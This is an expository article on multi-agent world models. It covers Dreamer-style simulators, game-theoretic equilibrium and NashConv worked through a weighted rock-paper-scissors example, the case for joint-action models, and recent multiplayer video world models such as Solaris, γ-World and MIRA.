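# Multi-agent world models and the prediction of strategic behaviour

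## World models, games and Nash equilibrium

A world model is a learned simulator. Given a record of past events and an action, it predicts the next state of an environment or the next camera image, and often the reward. Researchers build world models so that a robot or a game-playing program can practise in simulation, because practice in the real world is slow, expensive or dangerous. Most world models are built for a single agent. A multi-agent world model has to simulate an environment in which several agents pursue their own goals and each agent's best action depends on what the others do, as with drivers at a junction, bidders at an auction or poker players. Game theory is the mathematics of such interdependent choices, and its central concept is the equilibrium that John Nash defined in 1950.

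### A world model with one agent

The phrase "world model" covers a good deal. In World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) it splits three ways, into renderers that output pixels for people to look at, simulators that output the state of a world, and planners that output actions. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by collecting rewards, has a narrower use for the term. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write it as a single conditional probability:

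$$P_\theta(s', o', r \mid s, a)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the agent's action, $r$ the reward, $s'$ the next state, $o'$ the next observation, and $\theta$ the network's adjustable numbers. If the agent cannot see the whole state, $s$ stands for a summary that the network computes from past observations and actions.

Dreamer, a family of algorithms developed largely at Google DeepMind, shows how this works in practice. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe its third version. Imagine a robot in a maze, seeing through a camera. One pass of the loop goes like this:

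1. An encoder network compresses the camera image $x_t$ into a short code $z_t$. The encoder also receives $h_t$, a running memory of the episode, so that two identical-looking corridors can get different codes if the robot reached them by different routes.
2. The robot acts. A sequence model updates the memory, $h_{t+1} = f(h_t, z_t, a_t)$, and a dynamics predictor turns $h_{t+1}$ into a probability distribution over the next code. It does this before the next image arrives.
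3. From memory and code together, further networks reconstruct the image, predict the reward, and predict whether the episode continues.
4. The next image arrives, the encoder produces the actual code, and training reduces the gap between prediction and outcome.

The training loss has three parts. The first penalises errors in the reconstructed image, the reward and the continuation signal. The second measures how far the predicted distribution over codes is from the one the encoder produces once it has the image, and pulls the prediction towards the encoder's output. The third, at a tenth of the weight, pulls the encoder towards the prediction, which favours codes that are easy to predict.

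The policy can then be trained without new camera images. Dreamer starts from a situation in its stored experience, and a policy network, which Hafner and colleagues call the actor, picks an action. The dynamics predictor supplies the next code, the reward network supplies a reward, and the actor picks again, and so on for 16 steps. A second network, the critic, estimates the rewards beyond the sixteenth step. Training then makes the actor more likely to choose actions that turned out better than the critic estimated. A sequence of predicted steps like this, in which the model receives its own earlier predictions as input, is called a rollout. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, reserves the word "trajectory" for sequences from the real environment. The distinction matters because small errors can compound over a rollout. The actor also continues to act in the real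 environment, and the new experience is used in the next round of training.

A rollout therefore has two ingredients. The world model supplies consequences and the policy supplies actions, and neither produces a future without the other.

Single-agent world models go back to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. Around 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a controller with an extra module that predicts future inputs, and Richard Sutton's Dyna trained a policy on a mixture of real and simulated experience. Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea for deep networks in 2018, training an encoder, a predictor and a small controller one after the other, whereas Dreamer trains its parts at the same time. DeepMind's MuZero predicts only the quantities needed for planning, without reconstructing images. The third version of Dreamer learned more than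 150 tasks with one configuration and collected diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* without human data. The fourth, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learned to collect diamonds from recordings alone, without interacting with the game during training, although the task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on three recent Dreamer designs, which differ mainly in the kind of network that carries the memory.

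The Dreamer models all have a single action $a$ in the formula. It may include both a mouse movement and a key press, but these come from one player. The models treat any other players as part of the environment. In an Atari game such as *Pong*, where the machine moves the opposing paddle, the model predicts that paddle along with the ball. This works well enough while the paddle follows a fixed rule. A human opponent who notices a weakness and changes tactics does not follow a fixed rule, and the formula has no variable for that opponent's actions.

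### The formal game

Game theorists come at the matter from the other side. As Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the contrast, game theory usually takes the rules as known and computes strategies, while multi-agent reinforcement learning takes the rules as unknown and lets the agents learn by interacting. One formal object serves both camps, the partially observable stochastic game, which *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) credits to Hansen and colleagues in 2004. With small differences of notation from the version that Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, use for two players, it consists of:

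- players $1, \dots, n$;
- a set of states $S$, one of which, $s_0$, is the starting state;
- for each player $i$ a set of actions $A_i$. The list of what every player does at one step, $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, is the joint action;
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ if the players take joint action $a$ in state $s$;
- for each player an observation function $O_i(s)$, which determines what player $i$ sees in state $s$;
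- for each player a reward function $R_i(s, a)$.

With $n = 1$ this is the setting of the robot in the maze. With more players, both the next state and each player's reward depend on the whole joint action. A player may also see very little of the state. Vojtěch Kovařík and colleagues, in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (2019), split each observation into a private part and a public part that everyone knows everyone has received. In Texas hold'em poker a player's own cards are private, while the cards on the table and all the bets are public. (The histories that one player cannot tell apart form that player's information set, and the histories consistent with everything public form a public state.)

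A policy, or strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action based on what a player has observed and done so far. Player $i$'s policy $\pi_i$ maps the player's own record $(o_i^0, a_i^0, o_i^1, \dots, o_i^t)$ to a distribution over $A_i$, and it cannot depend directly on the true state. The list of all players' policies, $\pi$, determines each player's expected total reward, $u_i(\pi)$. The ingredients listed above do not include policies, just as the rules of poker do not specify how anyone plays.

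Games can be classified by how the players' rewards relate. In a zero-sum game the rewards sum to zero, $\sum_i R_i(s,a) = 0$, so with two players one wins exactly what the other loses. In a cooperative game all players receive the same reward, as when an operator scores a fleet of robots as a team. Mixed-motive games lie between these two. A standard example is a couple who want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other football. In *OpenSpiel*, a widely used software library of games and algorithms, Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019) use the broader label "general-sum", which formally places no restriction on the rewards.

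### Best responses, equilibrium and NashConv

A best response for player $i$ is a policy that earns the player the most possible against the other players' policies, written $\pi_{-i}$. When those policies are fixed, finding a best response is an ordinary single-agent problem, because the opponents are part of the environment. A method such as Dreamer is in principle suitable for this. The problem becomes difficult when the opponents are also looking for best responses.

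A Nash equilibrium is a list of policies in which every player's policy is a best response to the rest, so that no player gains by changing alone. Nash's theorem, as stated in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, guarantees at least one equilibrium in every game with finitely many players and strategies, provided that players may randomise. A game can have several equilibria. For the couple, both going to the opera is an equilibrium and so is both going to football, and if each follows a different equilibrium they spend the evening apart. This mismatch cannot happen in two-player zero-sum games, because any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other, as Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) note in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*.

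Learned policies rarely sit exactly at an equilibrium, so researchers need a measure of distance. The usual one is NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone to a best response:

$$\mathrm{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \Big[ \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi) \Big]$$

No bracket can be negative, since a player can always keep the current policy and gain nothing. The sum is therefore zero only when every bracket is zero, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) uses the name "Nash gap" for the same quantity. In a two-player zero-sum game, the terms $u_1(\pi)$ and $u_2(\pi)$ cancel, so NashConv equals player 1's payoff when player 1 best-responds to player 2, minus player 1's payoff when player 2 best-responds to player 1.

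Papers also report "exploitability", and its definition matters when comparing numbers. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as the largest gain available to any single player, whereas NashConv is the sum of all players' gains. Holeček and Lisý compute exact best responses only where they can search the whole game tree. For their two largest games, they train ten separate learners for each seat against the frozen policy and keep the best result. This limited search can miss the true best response, so it gives a lower bound on the real NashConv.

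### Rock-paper-scissors with paper doubled

A variant of rock-paper-scissors illustrates this. The winner gains a point and the loser loses one, these payoffs double whenever either player chooses paper, and a tie pays 0. Holeček and Lisý use this variant to test world models. The version in their appendix, which doubles the payoffs for scissors instead, and the version that Brown and colleagues study are both the same game with the moves relabelled. The table shows the reward of the player who chooses the row. The other player receives the same number with the opposite sign.

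| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | −2 | +1 |
| paper | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| scissors | −1 | +2 | 0 |

As a stochastic game, it has one state, in which both players choose among three actions, and then it ends. There are no chance events and nothing to observe beforehand, but each player chooses without knowing the other's move. Lanctot and colleagues point out that the players can take turns without changing the game. The first player writes a move on a piece of paper and lays it face down, the second does the same, and they turn both over. The second player moves later but cannot tell which of the three moves the first player made.

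No pair of certain moves is an equilibrium. Whatever the two have settled on, at least one of them would rather have played something else. So the players must randomise. Suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. Reading along the rows of the table, the three moves earn on average:

- rock: $s - 2p$
- paper: $2r - 2s$
- scissors: $2p - r$

In equilibrium each player must earn exactly 0, because the game is symmetric and a losing player could break even by copying the opponent's probabilities. No move can therefore earn more than 0 against an equilibrium mixture, which requires $s \le 2p$, $r \le s$ and $2p \le r$. Together these conditions give $2p \le r \le s \le 2p$, so $r = s = 2p$. Since the probabilities add up to 1, $5p = 1$. In the only equilibrium, both players choose rock with probability 2/5, paper with probability 1/5 and scissors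 with probability 2/5.

Paper wins 2 points against rock but also loses 2 to scissors, so an opponent can profit against a player who uses it a third of the time. Against uniform play, where each move has probability 1/3, rock earns $(0 - 2 + 1)/3 = -1/3$, paper earns $(2 + 0 - 2)/3 = 0$, and scissors earns $(-1 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1/3$, so scissors is the best response. If both players are uniform, each earns 0 and could gain 1/3 by switching to scissors while the other stays uniform. NashConv is the sum of these individual gains, 2/3. Exploitability, if defined as the largest single gain, would be 1/3. The players cannot both realize their gains, because if both switch to scissors they tie every round at 0, and rock becomes the best response.

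Two players who always choose rock have a NashConv of 4, because each could win 2 by switching to paper. When an equilibrium player faces a uniform player, NashConv is 1/3. The equilibrium player could gain 1/3 by always playing scissors, while the uniform player cannot gain anything, because every move and every mixture of moves earns exactly 0 against an equilibrium opponent. For the same reason, the equilibrium player cannot be exploited but also does not profit from an opponent's mistakes.

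Brown and colleagues point out that, in their version of the game, someone who knows only that rock, paper and scissors are each worth 0 in equilibrium cannot recover the probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. Another mixture would not be an equilibrium because the opponent would respond to it, and values computed against a fixed opponent leave out that response.

### What the rules leave open

This game has nine joint actions, and the outcome of each is certain. Holeček and Lisý remark that a world model in the form of a plain table therefore needs just nine transitions, one for each cell. With those, it predicts every reward correctly, and more data could not improve it.

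The table alone cannot forecast the next hundred rounds between two particular people, because a rollout needs actions and the table contains only their consequences. Somebody has to supply a policy for each player, and the forecast depends heavily on which policies they supply, even though every resulting forecast is consistent with the rules of the game. If both players choose uniformly at random, 4 rounds in 9 (about 44%) end with a 2-point win. If both play the equilibrium, 8 rounds in 25 (32%) do. If both always play rock, none do. If one player has begun to notice the other's habits, the proportion gradually changes.

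A world model predicts the result of an action, but a rollout also needs a policy to choose the actions. In single-agent training this need was easy to miss, because the policy belonged to the agent being trained and was always available. In a two-player game, the other player's actions come from a policy that the modeller does not control and may never have observed. A larger or more accurate simulator does not supply that policy, and neither do the video models that now generate one game for several players at once. For example, a nine-cell table gives the result of every pair of moves in rock-paper-scissors, but it does not predict which moves the players will choose. Forecasting their play also requires a model of how they choose, which has to account for their goals, what they conceal, how they learn and what they expect of one another.

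## Separating the rules of the world from the choices of the players

Many world models learn the rules of an environment together with the behaviour of the other agents in it. Cavolowsky (2025), in *Building Better Multi-Agent Systems*, gives the example of two quadcopters carrying a heavy load. The downwash from each disturbs the other, so the load's next position depends on both sets of commands. A world model that receives only the first quadcopter's commands can still predict the load's movement fairly well, as long as the second flies as it did in the training data. If a software update changes how the second one flies, the predictions go wrong, even though the aerodynamics haven't changed.

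### Two factors in one prediction

Suppose for the moment that everyone can see the state $s$. The probability that player $i$ observes $o_i'$ after taking action $a_i$ is

$$P(o_i' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\; P(o_i' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

The sum runs over the other players' possible actions, $a_{-i}$. The first factor is the probability that they take those actions, which comes from their policies. The second factor is the probability of the observation given the joint action, which comes from the rules of the game. A one-sided model, which receives only $a_i$, learns the left-hand side without separating the two factors. A joint-action model learns only the second factor, and predicting the observation from $a_i$ alone also requires the first, which must come from another source.

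The formula assumes that the others choose without seeing $a_i$. The same assumption lets the first factor split further when there are several other players. *Decentralized Transformers with Centralized Aggregation are Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent World Models* (2024), which introduced the MARIE system, writes the joint policy as a product of individual policies, each depending only on what that agent has observed so far. Similarly, a traffic forecaster in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) samples a movement for each of eight road users at each time step, treating these movements as independent given the scene and everyone's earlier movements, so two drivers can react to each other only from one step to the next.

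When player $i$ cannot see the state, the sum also has to cover the histories $h$ that are compatible with the player's own record $\tau_i$:

$$P(o_i' \mid \tau_i, a_i) = \sum_{h,\,a_{-i}} P(h \mid \tau_i)\; \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid h)\; P(o_i' \mid h, a_i, a_{-i})$$

The new term, $P(h \mid \tau_i)$, also depends on the other players' policies. In poker, a large bet is evidence of a strong hand only if this opponent tends to bet heavily on strong hands. Holeček and Lisý describe a possible failure in Battleship, where each player hides a fleet on a grid. A one-sided model trained on old games may predict where the enemy ships lie from correlations with the player's own layout. A shot that contradicts the prediction then disrupts the model's representation of the game and all the planning that follows from it.

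The last factor stays fixed when a player learns and changes policy, because the rules do not depend on anyone's policy. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the term "perspective environment" for the world as one agent experiences it, including the other agents. Even if the rules and an agent's own policy never change, its average reward can rise or fall because the other agents have updated their policies.

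The split also keeps data useful after players change their behaviour. A record that rock lost 2 points to paper stays true however the players behave now, whereas a record that leaves out the opponent's move reflects how often the opponent chose paper at the time. With a joint-action model, researchers can therefore gather data using exploratory policies that try every action, then run rollouts with the players' current policies.

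### What rock is worth

The variant of rock-paper-scissors with paper doubled has only one state, so its factorisation is a short sum. Rock earns 0 against rock, −2 against paper and +1 against scissors. A one-sided model that predicts the average reward of each move learns one of the columns below, depending on the opponent in its training data.

| | against uniform play | against equilibrium play | against a player who always plays scissors |
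|---|---|---|---|
| rock | −1/3 | 0 | +1 |
| paper | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| scissors | +1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Rock is a losing move in the first column, a neutral one in the second and the best move in the third. The rules would seem to have changed to someone who inspected only the model.

If half the training rounds are against the uniform player and half against the scissors player, the model learns that rock is worth $(-1/3 + 1)/2 = +1/3$, which is wrong against both. Rock is the best move in this blended model, so a policy trained inside it will play rock and lose an average of a third of a point per round to the uniform player. A joint-action model instead learns the payoffs for all nine pairs of moves. Anyone with an estimate of an opponent's move probabilities can use those payoffs to compute each move's average value against that opponent, but cannot recover the nine payoffs from one set of averages.

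### The argument that joint training is necessary

Holeček and Lisý argue that in adversarial games, training on the joint action is "a mathematical necessity". Their argument concerns a learner meant to model the rules independently of any opponent, but which records only its own actions and observations.

Such a learner has to infer the opponent's action from its effects. This requires that, for a given state and action by the learner, different opponent actions lead to different distributions over the next state. Holeček and Lisý call this condition action identifiability. The rock-paper-scissors variant meets it if the reward counts as part of the outcome, since a player who chose rock can infer the opponent's move from the result of 0, −2 or +1. Identifying actions is harder in the card game Goofspiel, where both players bid a card for a prize and the higher card wins. In the version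 that Holeček and Lisý use, the players learn who won but do not see each other's cards, so someone who loses with a 2 cannot tell whether the opponent played a 3 or a 5.

Telling the outcomes apart still does not show where they came from. Suppose a slot machine has three levers, the rock lever pays 0, −2 or +1 with probability 1/3 each, and the other two levers copy the other rows of the payoff table. A player's record at this machine would have exactly the same statistics as a record of games against a uniform opponent. The machine's randomness is part of the world, while the opponent's comes from a person who may play differently tomorrow, but no amount of one-sided data from that period can distinguish the two cases. Holeček and Lisý call this "policy-physics entanglement". The learner ends up with a model of what they call the joint system, which is the world together with that particular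 opponent.

In a zero-sum game, the opponent also gains from the confusion. Suppose the opponent has always played scissors. The one-sided model values rock at +1, so a policy trained inside the model plays rock every time. If the opponent then switches to paper, the model still predicts +1 per round while the player loses 2, until enough new data arrives to correct the model. The opponent only needs to know that the player keeps choosing rock, not that a world model exists. Holeček and Lisý expect a strong opponent to look for the actions on which the model is most wrong.

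They conclude that the model should receive both players' actions during training, as it does in their own system, NashDreamer. The argument is sound when the goal is to learn the rules separately from the opponent's behaviour, but it is weaker as a claim about prediction in general. They concede part of this, noting that two opponent actions with the same effect do no harm to a model that only has to predict the effect.

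### The experiment

Holeček and Lisý tested the claim on their rock-paper-scissors variant. They trained two versions of a world model with the same architecture, training objective and optimiser. One version received both players' actions and observations, while the other used a separate model for each player that received only that player's actions and observations. They trained each version for 1,000 gradient steps with ten random seeds, and compared thousands of rollouts with the true game at each checkpoint.

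Within 100 steps, both versions learned when the game ends and which moves are legal. Both also learned to predict the observations, the joint version after about 200 steps and the one-sided version after about 600. Only the joint version learned to predict the rewards. Its error fell to zero, while the one-sided version's error rose during training to about 1.0.

Even a one-sided model that had learned everything it could would show some of that error. The test compares the predicted reward with the result of each round, and one player's move is not enough to predict that result when the opponent randomises. Against an equilibrium opponent, a model that correctly values rock at 0 still misses the actual result by 0.8 points on average, because rock earns −2 a fifth of the time and +1 two fifths of the time. A high error therefore does not by itself show that the model has confused the opponent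 with the rules. The rise in error during training is stronger evidence of this confusion. Holeček and Lisý attribute the rise to the model's dependence on past play, which is consistent with what entanglement would produce when both policies are changing. Comparing the model's average predictions with the averages implied by the opponent's current probabilities would have separated the error due to entanglement from the error due to randomness.

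### When one player's record is enough

If the other players' policies never change, both factors in the formula are constant, and so is their product. A one-sided model is then adequate. It cannot identify which regularities come from the rules, but this does not matter if the players are always the same. One example is the Atari opponent that moves its paddle by a fixed program. Another is a large population of strangers whose habits change slowly, provided the mix of people is the same in use as in training.

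*MA-Dreamer* (2022) defends one-sided models even when the other agents are changing. It accepts that reinforcement learning needs a stationary environment, but argues that this "is not a limitation for world models" because they use supervised learning, which is more stable. The stability claim is right, since a network fitted to shifting data will usually settle on a prediction, but that prediction can be wrong. In the mixed-data example, the network settled on +1/3 for rock, which was wrong for both opponents. *MA-Dreamer* itself trains a global model alongside the individual ones.

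Another fix is to give the model a label for the opponent. A model given the scissors player's label can keep that player's column separate from the uniform player's. Holeček and Lisý discuss an aerial combat program by Tianyu Lu and Bing Chen that does this with a learned vector for each opponent. They object that a new opponent has no vector, so the program has to start from a random one. Labels therefore work mainly for a known group of opponents.

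### Actions that nobody recorded

A joint-action model needs a record of what everyone did, which is often unavailable. Video of a football match or a busy junction shows movements but not the decisions or steering commands behind them. Researchers have tried to infer the missing actions as latent actions. An inference network takes two successive frames and picks one code from a short list. A second network is trained to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier frames and the code. Because the list is short, the code can hold only what the earlier frames could not predict, which researchers hope is the action. Google DeepMind's Genie used this method in 2024 to learn controllable platform games from unlabelled video.

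With several players, the identifiability argument limits what this method can recover. In the rock-paper-scissors variant it could recover the opponent's move completely, because a player who chose rock and received −2 must have faced paper, even if the network's label for that move is "code 2". In Goofspiel, no code can distinguish a 3 from a 5 when both beat a 2, at least until later rounds reveal more. At the slot machine, the codes would capture the machine's random draws, and a researcher might mistake them for the moves of an opponent who does not exist. A code can also be inferred only after the frame it explains has occurred, so predicting the next frame still requires probabilities for the codes, which are the first factor.

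The two factors are much easier to separate when the logs include actions. In *Grounded Answers for Multi-agent Decision-making Problem through Generative World Model*, Liu, Yang and colleagues trained a transformer on recorded battles from the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Each record lists the state and what every agent on the team observed and did, and the network learns to predict the next item in the list. Its predictions of actions estimate the first factor, and its predictions of states estimate the second. The researchers use both to train new policies inside the predicted battles, with a penalty for straying too far from actions to which the network assigns high probability, because the network has little basis for predicting what follows from actions that the logs do not contain.

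One network can model both the rules of the world and the players' choices, provided that it represents actions as separate items. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes single-agent models of this type, which learn the joint distribution of future observations and actions. A model that outputs only images offers no way to replace one player's policy with another.

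### Joint training and separate play

A common objection to joint models is that agents lack the joint information when they have to act. A poker player does not see the other hands, and a robot may have no radio link to its teammates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating a team as a single agent because the resulting policy may require information that no individual has at run time. It also notes that ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions.

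The usual reply is an arrangement called centralised training with decentralised execution. The joint information goes into the world model, and the policies never receive it. One step of a training rollout works like this:

1. Each agent's policy picks an action using only that agent's own record.
2. The world model receives all the actions and predicts what each agent will observe next.
3. Each agent adds its own predicted observation to its own record, and the next step begins.

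After training, the developers can discard the joint model, because each policy runs on the same kind of input that it had in the rollouts. The objection about size applies mainly to a single controller that has to choose among millions of joint actions. A joint-action model takes ten actions as ten separate inputs, although it still has to generalise because no training set will contain more than a fraction of the combinations.

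Separating the rules of the world from the players' choices requires access to every player's actions during training. Self-play provides this access automatically, because the same developer runs all the players. A company that bids against real competitors has it only if the auctioneer publishes the bids.

### World models for cooperative teams

Most work on joint-action models has studied teams, whose members have no reason to hide anything from one another. The standard test is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from *StarCraft II*. Each program controls one soldier and sees only its surroundings, and the team has to defeat an enemy force. Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt (2026) explain in *MA-JEPA* that a one-sided model struggles here because whether an enemy survives the next moment depends on how many of the team are shooting at it.

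*Scalable Multi-Agent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Egorov and Shpilman, 2022) introduced MAMBA, an early system of this kind that extends the second version of Dreamer. Every agent has its own copy of the world model, and each update uses the latent states and actions of the whole team. During play the agents keep their models up to date by sending one another their latent states, at 160 bits per message, and the method assumes that they can also see one another's last actions. With 100,000 steps of experience MAMBA came close to perfect play on the easy maps, and with more it won nearly half its battles on very hard ones. Given the same amount of experience, it beat every method without a world model that Egorov and Shpilman tried. In Flatland, a simulation of railway traffic, it did much better with 5 and 10 trains than a version of the winning entry from a 2020 competition. With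 15 trains it learned more slowly but reached a comparable level.

MAMBA is limited to cooperative settings because its agents' messages truthfully describe what the sender's model contains. Egorov and Shpilman point out that competitors would receive these messages as well as allies. Holeček and Lisý add that rational players in a zero-sum game would ignore or exploit such a channel.

*Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou, 2025) uses almost the opposite design. The dynamics model in its system, MATWM, is one-sided. It receives one agent's state and action and treats the teammates as part of the environment, much as an Atari model treats the machine's paddle. A separate network, the teammate predictor, estimates the probability of each teammate's next action from what the agent itself has seen, and is trained on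 the teammates' actual actions. The agent's policy receives these probabilities, but the dynamics model does not. MATWM therefore estimates the first factor, the teammates' choices, and uses it to choose actions, but its predictions of the next state still combine both factors.

Across twelve StarCraft maps, with 50,000 or 200,000 steps of experience on each, MATWM won 61% of battles on average. MARIE won 57%, MAMBA 45%, and the best method without a world model 24%. Removing MATWM's teammate predictor lowered the win rate from 65% to 0% on a map with eight marines a side and from 83% to 65% on one with three, but slightly raised the score in a cooperative version of *Pong*. The predictor seems to matter most in large teams that have to act together.

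MATWM must also adapt to teammates whose policies change during training. Deihim and colleagues train the model mainly on recent experience. When they sampled old and new experience equally, the win rate on the eight-marine map fell from 65% to 52%. Even with mostly recent data, performance sometimes dipped and then recovered. They suspect that the model temporarily lagged behind the agents' current policies, which *MA-Dreamer*'s argument about supervised learning does not rule out.

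Kaplowitz and colleagues returned to joint dynamics in September 2026, without the messages. In their system, MA-JEPA, a joint predictor uses every agent's state and action to predict a compressed summary of what each agent will observe next. Each agent combines this summary with its own memory, as it would a real observation. The joint predictor runs only in training. MA-JEPA had or shared the best average win rate on four of eight maps. Its closest rival was DMAWM, another world model from 2026, which also separates the agents from a shared model of the environment. On one of the hardest maps, MA-JEPA won 66% of games to DMAWM's 50%, though DMAWM's results there varied enormously between runs. MA-JEPA trailed by 74% to 96% on a map where soldiers must repeatedly strike and retreat. Kaplowitz and colleagues suspect that this manoeuvre takes longer than their rollouts.

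Both studies include one difficult map with the same budget of 200,000 steps. MATWM won 7% of its battles there, MA-JEPA 78% and DMAWM 75%. Much of this gap must come from differences in design or set-up other than the joint dynamics, because MARIE and MAMBA also pool information across the team, yet they won 14% and 0% in the tests by Deihim and colleagues. The two studies also average their runs differently.

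In all of these StarCraft battles, the joint action covers only the learning team. The game's built-in program controls the enemy soldiers, and every model learns their behaviour as part of its dynamics. This one-sided treatment does no harm when the opponent is fixed. The results show that teams can learn quickly inside such models, but they do not test the argument about adversaries, because the enemy never learns. If a learning opponent controlled the enemy soldiers, the models' predictions of their movements would become outdated, even in the systems that record every teammate's action.

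## Models that generate one world for several players

Video world models generate images well enough for a person to play in them, whereas the StarCraft models predict only compact codes. Most recent video models use diffusion. The network starts with random noise in place of the next frames and removes it step by step, guided by the earlier frames and the player's button presses. Until recently, nearly all of these models took input from only one player. With several players, the model has to draw the same world from several viewpoints, so that a wall built by one player also appears in the others' views. It also has to match each player's button presses to the right character.

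### From one set of controls to several

Microsoft's World and Human Action Model (WHAM), published in 2025, learned from a four-against-four video game. According to *MIRA* (Hu, Volhejn and colleagues, 2026), the model is in effect one-sided, since it receives one player's controls and treats the other seven players as part of the environment.

Enigma Labs' *Multiverse* simulates a race between two players, each with their own set of keys. One drives a silver car at the top of the screen and the other drives a blue car at the bottom. According to GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo 4 Used to Train World’s First AI-Generated Multiplayer Tech Demo*, the training data came from one track in the 2004 game *Gran Turismo 4*, which Enigma Labs modified to stage one-against-one races with the computer driving. The network receives the two players' frames stacked like the red, green and blue layers of a photograph,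 and outputs the next pair in the same form. This stacking requires very little change to an ordinary video model, but it treats two views from different places as layers of one image.

*Solaris* (Savva, Michel and colleagues, 2026) simulates two players in *Minecraft*, a game about digging and building with blocks, and keeps their views separate. The model cuts each compressed frame into pieces called tokens and puts both players' tokens in one sequence. Attention, an operation by which each token draws information from the others, then passes information between the players. A learned label on each token marks which player's view it belongs to. The training data is 12.64 million frames from scripted bots that build, fight, dig and chase each other.

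Savva and colleagues also built a version of their model, Solaris, with stacked frames, and compared the two by having a vision-language model answer simple questions about the generated videos. When one player built something in front of the other, the stacked version never showed the structure in the observer's view, while Solaris showed it 21% of the time. When both players turned to face the same way or opposite ways, Solaris got the relation between their views right in 71% of cases and the stacked version in about half, roughly the same as guessing. The stacked version did better at simple movement, scoring 77% to Solaris's 68%, but it also moved players who had pressed nothing. Solaris has a more basic weakness, which is that the worlds it generates for the two players gradually stop matching once they lose sight of each other. This matters in games with ambushes, where the most important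 events happen out of sight.

### A shared state, and more players

*Agora-1* (Cameron, 2026) describes a model of the shooting game *GoldenEye* built by Odyssey, a company that develops world models. The model stores the state of the game separately from the images and uses two networks. The first learned from the game's internal data how the players' actions change the state, which includes each player's position and health. The second draws that state from each player's viewpoint. The two networks correspond to the transition function and the observation functions of a stochastic game. A player hiding behind a wall still has a position in the state, even if no one can see them.

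This design requires the game's internal data, and no equivalent data is available for a video of a street. Cameron calls the current state model "relatively simple", and The Decoder's *Agora-1 turns the N64 classic GoldenEye into a playable AI simulation* describes the demo as set in a simple level for up to four players.

Solaris has learned labels for two players and so has none for a third. Numbering the players would allow more of them, but it would place player 1 closer to player 2 than to player 4, and nothing in the game corresponds to that. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Gamma-World*, instead assign each player a corner of a regular simplex, the shape whose corners are all equally far apart. With three corners it is an equilateral triangle, and with four a tetrahedron. For $V$ corners $s_1, \dots, s_V$ at distance 1 from the centre,

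$$\|s_v - s_w\|^2 = \frac{2V}{V-1} \quad \text{for every pair } v \neq w$$

γ-World assigns each player one of four corners and uses that corner's coordinates to rotate the internal vectors of the player's tokens. The model was trained on two players, who received two randomly chosen corners at every training step. This prevented the network from associating any behaviour with a particular corner, so at run time it can assign the spare corners to a third and fourth player.

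In Solaris, every player's tokens attend to every other player's, so the computation grows with the square of the number of players. In γ-World, tokens from different players exchange information only through eight shared "hub" tokens per compressed frame, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of players. The evidence that γ-World can go from two players to four consists of example clips.

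γ-World scored far better than Solaris on two-player *Minecraft* by Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real clips (lower is better). In the building test it scored 265 to Solaris's 449. The two systems start from different pretrained video models, which probably explains much of the gap. *Multics* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later rebuilt both designs on the same base model with the same data, and γ-World's advantage disappeared. With four players, the Solaris design scored 172 and the γ-World design 200.

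Multics generates up to ten views of the shooting game *Counter-Strike 2*. It groups players by how close together they have recently been and whether they were looking the same way, and it updates the groups every 48 frames. Members of a group exchange information directly, while the groups communicate through a small set of global tokens. A version trained on four players also ran with ten, using 9.6 trillion operations for attention, compared with 69.1 trillion for the Solaris design. It scored 51.5% on a measure of whether overlapping views agree, compared with 47.8% for the Solaris design and 49.1% for the γ-World design.

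Huang and colleagues argue that a single shared channel mixes up unrelated events. In their example clips from the γ-World design, events elsewhere on the map interfere with whether a player aims or holds fire. Such misattribution would be serious in a simulator meant for strategic play, but the scores give no sign that it is common. With four players, a separate network recovered each player's actions from the generated video with an accuracy of about 94 out of 100 for all three designs. However, a measure averaged over many ordinary actions might miss occasional errors that matter a great deal to the player.

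### MIRA and four-player Rocket League

MIRA is the most thoroughly tested of these models. It simulates *Rocket League*, a video game similar to football in which two teams of two cars drive, jump and fly to hit a large ball. Hu and colleagues at General Intuition, Epic Games and the research laboratory Kyutai recorded 82,983 matches, about 10,000 hours of play. A separate copy of Nexto, the strongest publicly available *Rocket League* bot, drove each car. Nexto learned by self-play and reads the exact state of the game, whereas MIRA learned only from the videos and key presses.

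One step of the simulation works as follows:

1. An encoder compresses each player's view into a grid of numbers, ten times per second of play.
2. The model stacks the four grids into one tall grid, so that attention can run across all four views.
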